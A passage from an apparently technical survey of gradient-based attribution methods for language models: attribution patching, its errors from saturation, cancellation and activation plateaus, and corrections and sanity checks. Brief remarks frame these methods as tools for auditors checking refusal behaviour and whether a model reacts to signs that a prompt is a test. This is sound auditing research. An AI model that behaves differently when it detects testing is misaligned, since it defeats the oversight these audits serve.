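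### How often attribution patching misses something

Kramár and colleagues ran both attribution patching and activation patching, using the real effects measured by activation patching to find the ones attribution patching missed. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the components were the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every position. In another, they were the individual neurons of the feedforward blocks. M was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

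Much of the study uses single pairs of prompts because patching everything takes a lot of compute. In one pair, the prompt gives the city as Barcelona and the model has to name the country, and the replacement activations come from the same prompt with Beijing as the city. Another pair uses a sentence about Michael giving Jessica a drink, similar to Nanda's example with John and Mary. A third consists of two unrelated pieces of text, to check that the method doesn't depend on closely matched prompts. The study also includes tests on two larger sets of prompts, one with 120 pairs.

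For Pythia-12B on the city prompts, they plotted each component's rank by real effect against its rank by attribution patching. Perfect estimates would put every point on the diagonal, but many components with large real effects, especially queries and keys, were far down the estimated ranking. Patching many of these queries and keys also changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation had hidden their effects.

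The repair for saturation is to stop using the gradient for the step that it gets wrong. For a patched query, the analyst recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there to the output:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{patched}} - w_k\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k}.$$

In the attention example, this formula uses a change in weight of −0.88 instead of −0.003. Keys need a similar calculation. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward runs, and it removed most of the misses among attention components on the city prompts. This method can't help when the saturated function lies further along the route.

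For cancellation, they introduced GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. If one of the blocked layers carries the opposing effect, the cancellation disappears in that pass. For a model with L layers, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{\Delta}_{\text{without layer }\ell}\right|.$$

Take the component with effects of +5 and −4.95, and put it in layer 3 of a ten-layer model, with the opposing effect running through layer 7. Blocking layer 7 gives an estimate of 5. Blocking layer 3 removes the component's own output and gives 0. Blocking any of the other eight layers changes nothing, so each gives 0.05. The sum is 5.4, and dividing by 9 gives 0.6, up from 0.05. (That this is close to the real 0.5 is luck. With more layers the score would be lower. GradDrop is there to move a missed component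 up the ranking, and the patch that follows measures its effect.)

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses among neurons on the city prompts. For three of them, Kramár and colleagues report the direct effect divided by the total effect, which is high when indirect effects cancel much of the direct effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if anything cancelled there, it must have been indirect effects cancelling each other.

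Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*. The study compares methods by how many forward runs they need to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Even without the repairs, attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching components in groups, and it was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated scraps of text. AtP\* still missed a small minority of components, so the gradient is a good filter overall but misses a few components badly.

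Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so GradDrop is less useful when the analyst averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For larger sets, they recommend the query-key repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Someone investigating one bad transcript is in the single-pair case, where cancellation is most likely to hide a real cause.

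The study covers one family of models and a handful of prompts. It tests whether the estimates rank components correctly, but not whether the estimates are the right size. It also looks only at small components. Kramár and colleagues are less sure that the gradient is a good approximation for larger changes, such as replacing a whole layer's output or the entire residual stream.

### A bound on what remains missed

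Components that belong at the top of the list may still be missing from it after either repair. The same study therefore patches many of the left-out components at once to test whether any were missed.

In each run, the analyst patches a random subset of components and records the change in M. After many runs, the analyst compares the average change for subsets that contained a given component with the average for subsets that didn't. Suppose the averages are 2.1 and 2.0, and the difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.05. If the component's real effect were 0.25, the measured difference would be (0.25 − 0.1)/0.05 = 3 standard errors too low, which would happen by chance about once in 700 times. The analyst can therefore be more than 99% confident that the effect is smaller than 0.25.

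Repeating the calculation for every component outside the top of the list and keeping the weakest result gives an upper bound on the largest effect the filter missed. Kramár and colleagues did this for every component outside the top 1,024. In one case, the filter had missed a large effect, and the bound fell to that effect's true size fairly early. In another, with a larger set of prompts, the filter had missed no large effects, and the bound kept falling as they added runs.

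The method assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Two components that matter only in combination can distort the estimates, though using small subsets reduces this problem because they rarely contain both. For an audit report, a bound such as "no omitted component changes the refusal score by more than 0.25, at 99% confidence" is much more useful than a ranked list alone.

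### Choosing a better path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, tried to avoid saturation by changing where they took the gradient. They scored the connections between a model's components (GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections) and looked for a small set, called a circuit, that could do a task while all the other connections carried activations from a contrasting prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection with a gradient at one point. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points on a straight line, as integrated gradients do. For one connection that Zhang and colleagues examined, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of that line.

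EAP-GP's path depends on the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the contrasting prompt. The table shows the results with 97.5% of connections removed. A faithfulness of 100% means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0% means it performs like the model on the contrasting prompt.

| Method | Faithfulness, completing a sentence with the right name | Faithfulness, choosing a larger number | Time, name task |
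|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain on the name task is large, but its explanation is less convincing. The output doesn't change along the flat parts of a straight path, so those parts should add nothing to the score. EAP-GP multiplies its average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, even though its path isn't straight, so its scores may not add up to the change in output. Suppose the output rises by 1, all in the middle three fifths of the straight path. If the new path avoids the flat parts, the average slope is 1/0.6 times as large, so the score is about 1.67 instead of 1. Such scores may still rank connections well, but they don't measure the connections' effects. Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT-2 models, and found that using more than five steps sometimes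 made the circuits worse.

An example in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that integrated gradients can miss an influence completely. It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2).$$

At (0, 0) the sum inside the brackets is −2, so the output and the gradient are both 0. On the straight line from a baseline of (−1, −1) to (0, 0), the sum rises from −4 to −2, so the gradient is zero along the whole path and both inputs get integrated gradients of zero. Yet raising x₁ from 0 to 2.1 changes the output to 0.1.

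The zeros are correct for that comparison, because the output is 0 at both ends, but they don't show whether x₁ could matter. With (2.1, 0) as the baseline, the exact integrated gradient of x₁ is −0.1, the full change in output. But only the first 5% of that path has any slope, so a calculation that takes the gradient at the end of each of 20 steps misses the slope and gives zero again. With 100 steps it gives −0.084. Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output would catch this error, but not the problem with the (−1, −1) baseline, where zero is the right total.

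Pramanik and colleagues point out that smooth functions such as GELU, which many language models use instead of ReLU, have nearly flat regions that cause the same problem. They propose adding second-order information about how the gradient changes, but in the ReLU example this information is also zero at (0, 0).

### Activation plateaus

A whole language model can also respond weakly to small changes and strongly to larger ones. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an activation near the start of GPT-2 Small in a random direction, keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from artificial activations with realistic averages and correlations, the probabilities began to change immediately.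 One possible explanation for the plateaus is that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts interfere slightly with one another, and the layers have learned to suppress small disturbances.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's final activation changed as they moved from one real activation to another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". They replaced the residual stream at the last word, after the first layer, with 50 mixtures of the activations from the two prompts. Moving from the first prompt's activation to the second's, the final activation barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and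 then barely changed again. Between two prompts with similar meanings, about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the change was nearly linear.

They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. If that trend continues, results from small models will make gradients look more reliable than they are in large ones. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used rotations instead of mixtures and report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*).

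In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) computed the Jacobians of the feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large at each step between two prompts. The Jacobians were small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary. Plateaus also became flatter as the number of layers between the change and the measurement grew, so a gradient taken early in a model is more likely to be misleadingly small than one taken late. Holding the feedforward outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, so the query-key repair would not fix this kind of flatness.

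Plateaus matter for safety audits because the behaviour an auditor is investigating may lie on the other side of a boundary. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then measured how quickly later activations change along it. They found two regions of slow change, which they call basins, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from compliant answers. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. An auditor who took the gradient in the middle of the compliance basin could get a small score for a direction that controls whether the model refuses.

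How far one has to push depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the change in next-token probabilities was up to about 70 times as large for the most responsive direction as for the least. They also measured the smallest rotation that takes the model off its plateau. Directions that stand for one concept, such as wealth or gender, took the model off the plateau sooner than mixtures of two. They described the boundary between two directions by

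$$x^p + y^p = 1,$$

where x and y are the amounts of each direction in the mixture, as fractions of the amount that would be enough alone. If only the overall size of the change mattered, p would be 2, and an even mixture would need 0.71 of each. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.4, so an even mixture needed 0.75 of each, about 6% more. That is a modest difference. Directions differ much more from one another: when the researchers first tried a single threshold for leaving the plateau, the least responsive directions never reached it and the most responsive crossed it after a very small rotation. No single step size suits them all.

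These results seem to conflict with the good performance of attribution patching in Pythia. Part of the reason is probably that plateau experiments replace the whole residual stream at a position, while Kramár and colleagues made much smaller changes by patching single neurons and parts of heads. Attribution patching can also still rank components correctly if a plateau shrinks all their scores by a similar factor. But the estimated effect sizes would be wrong, and it would be a mistake to conclude that a direction has no influence because its gradient is small.

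### Signs of the problem and a cheap test

A near-zero score may be misleading when the activation differs a lot between the two prompts, because then only the small gradient makes the score small. Attention weights close to 0 or 1 suggest saturation, and so does a score that becomes much larger when the analyst takes the gradient on the other prompt. A score that rises sharply when the analyst blocks one later layer suggests cancellation.

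The most informative test is to make the change at several sizes and run the model each time. The analyst replaces the activation a with a + tδ, where δ is the full difference in activation between the prompts and t is, for example, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the function is linear, the real effects grow in proportion to t and match the first-order estimates. The table shows the results for the attention weight, whose gap moves from 8 to −2, and for the component with opposing effects, whose indirect effect is assumed to be −4.95t + 0.45t², which gives −4.5 for the full change.

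| Fraction t of the full change | Attention weight: estimate | Attention weight: real | Opposing effects: estimate | Opposing effects: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0003 | −0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.0095 |
| 0.25 | −0.0008 | −0.0037 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | −0.0017 | −0.047 | 0.025 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | −0.0025 | −0.38 | 0.038 | 0.29 |
| 1 | −0.0034 | −0.88 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In both cases, the gradient's estimate is off by less than a factor of two at a tenth of the change, but badly wrong at full size. An auditor who checked the gradient only with a small change would wrongly trust it. To tell the cases apart, the analyst can hold the later layer's output constant and repeat the test. The component with opposing effects then changes M by 5t, in proportion to the size of the change, while the attention weight behaves as before.

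For whole residual-stream vectors, rotating from one activation to the other is better than mixing them. Halfway between two vectors of equal length at right angles, a mixture is only 71% as long as either, so the model might be reacting to the unusual length. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore rotate the direction and adjust the length gradually.

Testing five sizes takes five forward runs per component and prompt, which is practical for the few components or directions that a claim depends on, but not for every neuron in a large model. An auditor can test those few and a random sample from the bottom of the ranking, then use the subset test to bound the effect of the rest. If the output doesn't change at any size, that particular replacement has no net effect on those prompts, but the model may still hold the information elsewhere.

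## Measuring and correcting the error of a gradient estimate

An analyst can measure the error of a first-order estimate by making a change at several sizes and running the model each time, but this is practical for only a few components. Zhang and Wang instead predict the error by also computing how quickly the gradient changes along the patch. The prediction helps an analyst decide which estimates to distrust. Adding the predicted error to an estimate often improves it, but can also make it much worse.

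### Curvature along the patch

Let t go from 0 to 1 as the patch moves the activation from a to a + δ. The first-order estimate is the slope of M at t = 0, while the real effect is the average slope over the whole way. If the slope changes at a constant rate c, it has changed by c at the end, so its average is c/2 away from its starting value. The error of the estimate is then c/2. In general,

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

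H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for number i changes as number j changes. The product δᵀHδ is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by its two matching changes, δᵢ and δⱼ, and it equals c at the start of the patch. Φ is a remainder that accounts for any change in curvature along the patch.

For M(a) = a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the second derivative is 2 and δ is 2, so δᵀHδ = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Adding half of that, 4, to the first-order estimate of 4 gives 8, the real change. The result is exact because this function has the same curvature everywhere.

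The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch and L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along it. Halving the patch's length divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the correction works best for small patches.

Most of the curvature comes from later layers. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output when the neuron changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. An analyst therefore can't judge the estimate for a component by inspecting only that component.

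### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang divide the curvature term by the estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. If the remainder is small, the score equals the error as a fraction of the estimate, so at a score of 1, correcting for curvature could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. For M(a) = a², the score is 4/4 = 1 for the patch from 1 to 3 and 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 for the patch from 1 to 1.1.

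A threshold of 0.3, tested on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50% (its recall). It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of those flagged had errors that large (its precision). For every 1,000 components, that is about 144 correct flags, 256 false alarms and 18 missed bad estimates. In another experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so analysts should check how it behaves on their own prompts.

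The score worked much better on components with larger patches or larger effects. With the smallest quarter by either measure excluded, it ranked a bad estimate above a good one more than 97% of the time, compared with 70% for all components in Pythia-410M.

A low score can still be wrong because it depends only on the slope and curvature at the starting point. Suppose M rises by 0.01t along the patch and also jumps by 1 halfway. At the start, the slope is 0.01 and the curvature is zero, so the score is zero, although the real change is 1.01. Activation plateaus could produce misleadingly low scores in this way.

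### Computing the correction

An activation of 768 numbers has a Hessian with 589,824 entries, but the correction needs only its product with δ, called a Hessian-vector product:

1. Compute the gradient of M as usual, keeping a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ and add up, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, which gives the vector Hδ.
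4. Multiply Hδ by δ, add up, halve the result and add it to the first-order estimate.

For M(a) = a² and δ = 2, the gradient is 2a, and multiplying it by δ gives 4a. The derivative of 4a is 4, and multiplying that by δ gives 8. The correction is half of that, or 4. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

The correction also works on the earlier example of opposing effects, where M changes by 5t − 4.95t + 0.45t². The first-order estimate is 0.05 and the curvature term is 0.45, so the score is 9 and the corrected estimate is 0.5, which equals the true change in M.

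Saturation errors are harder to correct. When the gap in attention scores moves from 8 to −2, the first-order estimate of the change in weight is −0.003 and the curvature term is −0.017. The score of 5 flags the problem, but the corrected estimate is only −0.020, and the real change is −0.88. In the opposite direction, from −2 to 8, the first-order estimate of 1.05 is fairly close to the real 0.88. Adding the curvature term of 4.0 raises the estimate to 5.05, even though an attention weight can't exceed 1.

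Both failures come from assuming that the curvature at the start continues all the way. Zhang and Wang's remedy is to split a large patch into K equal steps and compute a new slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{K} = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\Big(s\cdot\nabla M(b_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{\top}H(b_j)\,s\Big),$$

where s = δ/K is one step and bⱼ = a + js is the activation after j steps. The limit on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K². For the move from 8 to −2, the estimates are as follows.

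| Steps | Slopes only | Slopes and curvature | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.003 | −0.020 | −0.88 |
| 2 | −0.23 | −0.74 | −0.88 |
| 5 | −0.75 | −0.95 | −0.88 |
| 10 | −0.82 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

In the opposite direction, five steps bring the absurd 5.05 down to 0.92.

### How well the correction works in language models

Zhang and Wang tested five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name (as in Nanda's example with John and Mary), complete a factual statement, and continue "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. M was the log-probability of the correct token. They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

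| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

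The correction works well on most of the name and year tasks. On the name task with Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error, as in the attention example. On factual recall, errors start at 50% to 60% in the larger models, and the correction hardly changes them.

The remaining errors are puzzling because smaller steps should bring the estimate ever closer to the real effect. Integrated gradients computed for one head at a time should do the same, since the slopes along a path add up to the change in output. Yet both methods leave an error of about 41% for Gemma 2 2B on facts. On Pythia-410M's name task, integrated gradients left an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the output jumps within a very short stretch of the path, or the gradient calculation and the patch measure slightly different things. A sensible precaution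 is to patch a few components and check that the estimates approach the measured effects as K grows.

The patch for the factual prompts was also crude, replacing one early token with a random one. When Zhang and Wang instead swapped one landmark for another, the one-step correction cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

On the name task, for example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small (L4H11) has the 7th-largest real effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so an analyst who followed up only the top 20 would miss it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the real effect, and moves the head up to 12th, within the top 20.

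### Correct the estimate or just patch?

For a short list of flagged components, patching is the better choice because it gives each component's exact effect in one forward run. A separate Hessian-vector product takes at least one more backward pass, which uses about twice as much compute as a forward run. Zhang and Wang note that integrated gradients for every head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days on a GPU, while their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours. But integrated gradients are a weak baseline, since patching each head takes far fewer runs.

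The correction can be faster than patching if the analyst computes one product for all components and splits it between them, as Zhang and Wang describe. Each component's share then includes its interactions with the others. For example, if M = a₁a₂ and the patches move components a₁ and a₂ from 0 to 1, patching either one alone leaves M unchanged, but the split gives each a correction of 0.5.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues use exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the others. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. The method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample from all parts of the ranking and adds the median error to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.03. The mean would be 0.106 because of the one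 outlier. Guided-AP uses the rest of its patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 patches per layer in Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than the Hessian-vector corrections at the settings tested. But the sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the top-ranked components instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

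Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%. But the same procedure raised the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, so an auditor should test a learned correction on new prompts before relying on it.

### Redundant attention and the dispute over GIM

If several components do the same job, a gradient can correctly estimate the effect of changing one of them and still mislead an analyst. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) traces one such case to the softmax in attention heads.

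Suppose an attention head can read from three positions with scores of 5, 5 and 0. The softmax gives the first two positions a weight of about 0.498 each and the third 0.003. The first two positions each supply a value of 1 and the third supplies 0, so the output is 0.997. If the first score drops to 0, the softmax moves nearly all of its weight to the second position, which supplies the same value, and the output falls by only 0.003. If the first two scores both drop to 0, the output falls by 0.33, a hundred times as much.

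The gradient shows why. Let wⱼ be the attention weight on position j, uⱼ its score before the softmax, and gⱼ the rate at which M changes with wⱼ. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial u_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If the positions with substantial weights all have the same g, their differences are zero, and only positions with tiny weights contribute. Edin and colleagues compare this to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Stopping only one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither caused the death. In real models, Edin and colleagues found such redundancy in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

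Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing the redundant scores together. It recomputes the softmax with all scores divided by 2, which makes the weights more even. In the example, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039, and the gradient at the first score grows at least fivefold.

GIM also treats the scaling factor in normalization layers as a constant, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations that depend on the same input. For M(a) = a × a, the first-order estimate of the drop from a = 3 to 0 is 18, and halving it gives the real drop of 9. But when a is patched from 1 to 3, the real change is 8, and halving makes the estimate worse by changing it from 4 to 2. Edin and colleagues call the halving an oversimplification, although it improved their results.

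The published evaluations of GIM seem to contradict each other. Edin and colleagues used it to choose connections for circuits and measured how well the circuits did the task. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain gradients. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, it did about as well as integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's estimates with the effects of patching single heads, and found that GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task with GPT-2 Small, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for plain gradients. But in another of their experiments, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

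Much of the disagreement arises because the evaluations measure different things. A method that estimates joint effects should overestimate the effect of patching one redundant head, but it may still lead to a better circuit. Edin and colleagues say that the right estimate depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes a change affects all the interacting scores.

Suppose a prompt says in two places that it is a test. Blocking the head's access to one mention may change nothing. That result is correct for that mention alone, but it is a poor reason to conclude that the model ignores signs of testing. GIM could flag both mentions, and patching them together would then measure their joint effect.

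### Relevance propagation as an alternative to gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it uses its own rules to divide the output score among the parts of the network that produced it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses these rules in attribution patching. It multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from relevance propagation instead of by the gradient, and it needs as little compute as attribution patching.

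RelP's rules mostly hold some nonlinear part of the network constant. The GELU function, for example, multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient accounts for how Φ changes with x, while RelP keeps Φ fixed at its current value. At x = −1, the gradient is −0.08 and Φ is 0.16. If a patch moves x from −1 to 2, the gradient predicts a change of −0.25 and RelP predicts 0.48. The real change is 2.11, so RelP gets the sign right but greatly underestimates the size.

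RelP also holds attention weights and normalization factors constant. This prevents a saturated softmax from distorting the score, but it also means the score ignores any effect a component has on which tokens an attention head attends to. Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier relevance method for discarding this information. A low RelP score is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis that a component works by redirecting attention.

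Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of name prompts. For the outputs of feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects measured by activation patching, and RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better on the residual stream, but its gains on attention outputs were smaller. A correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. RelP's rules also have to suit the model's architecture, and the tests covered only small and medium-sized models.

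### How much plain gradients get right

Plain gradients are often good enough for a first ranking. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching ordered 68% to 86% of pairs of attention heads correctly, depending on the model and task (reported as Kendall rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72). On GPT-2 Small's name task, it found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest effects. On broader sets of prompts, its median error was 4% to 7% for heads but 42% to 45% for the residual stream.

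A ranking that is good overall can still be poor for the most important components. The best rank correlation, 0.72, was for Gemma 2 2B on factual recall, where the estimated sizes of the top five effects were off by 52%. That correlation used scores averaged over many prompts. On individual prompts, attribution patching found only 47% of the five most important heads, which is a serious weakness for someone investigating a single transcript.

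In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on model failures from standard benchmarks for instruction following, tool use, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they found the token where the answer first went wrong and scored each input token by its contribution to the logit difference between the wrong token and a better one. They then masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

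| Method | Failures fixed, out of 60 | Average number of tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 58 (96.7%) | 3.7 |
| CP-LRP (relevance propagation) | 60 (100%) | 2.0 |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation) | 60 (100%) | 1.7 |

Plain gradients fixed nearly as many failures as the alternatives, but needed about twice as many masked tokens. A failure counted as fixed if the model merely stopped preferring the wrong token, and the comparison didn't include masking tokens at random, which might also fix some failures. The cases were also unusually clear, because Tan and colleagues kept only the failures that a single replacement token would have corrected, which were 17% to 41% of the total, depending on the benchmark.

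In one example, a user asked for a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, but the model wrote a comma. The plain gradient gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while relevance propagation emphasised "not allowed" and "commas". An analyst who saw only the gradient scores might conclude that the instruction about commas had little to do with the model's choice. Tan and colleagues take the example as a sign that gradients are less faithful here. It is weak evidence on its own, since an explanation can highlight the words a person would expect and still be wrong about the model, but the smaller number of masked tokens supports the same conclusion.

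## Control tests with random weights, repeated runs and planted causes

Analysts can test an attribution method on cases where they know what should happen, instead of judging whether its results look right. The attribution should change if they replace the model's weights with random numbers, and it should stay roughly the same if they draw a new sample of prompts from the same source. In a model built to rely on a known cue, the attribution should highlight that cue.

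### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomisation tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either progressively from the output layer down to the input or in one layer at a time, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what that second network learned about images and labels.

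They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | Maps after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM (gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Stayed the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the two above combined) | Stayed the same |
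| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. With shuffled labels, the maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit. An analyst judging by eye could easily have preferred these crisp maps to the noisier plain gradients.

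The mixed result for gradient times input has a simple explanation. Take four pixels, and compare a trained network's gradients with a random network's:

| Pixel value | Trained: gradient | Trained: product | Random: gradient | Random: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

If we ignore the signs, the pixels rank in the same order for both networks, because the pixel values vary much more than the gradients. If we include the signs, the rank correlation is −0.8. Adebayo and colleagues found that in Inception v3 the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, even though a bird was still recognisable in the maps.

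Attribution patching has a similar weakness, because a component with a large δ (the difference in activation between the prompts) can score highly with almost any gradient. To check for this, an analyst can randomise only the layers above the component, which leaves δ unchanged, and see whether the component keeps its rank.

### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A saliency map can also stay the same after the weights are randomized because it was right for both the trained and the random network. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network that responds to the picture will respond to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the original test, and that large photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

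They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image matters. In one, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the first. Networks that had not learned the task highlighted both halves. The trained network highlighted only the relevant half, both with plain gradients and with guided backpropagation, which had failed before. Their evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that whether a method passes depends on the task. For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to use prompts with several plausible causes. If "this is a test" is the only unusual phrase in a prompt, attribution on a model with random weights could highlight it too.

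Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps, depends on how the maps vary together. Two maps of unrelated noise don't vary together, so a method that ignored the model and produced fresh noise each time would get close to the best possible result. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highest-scoring regions of each image and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

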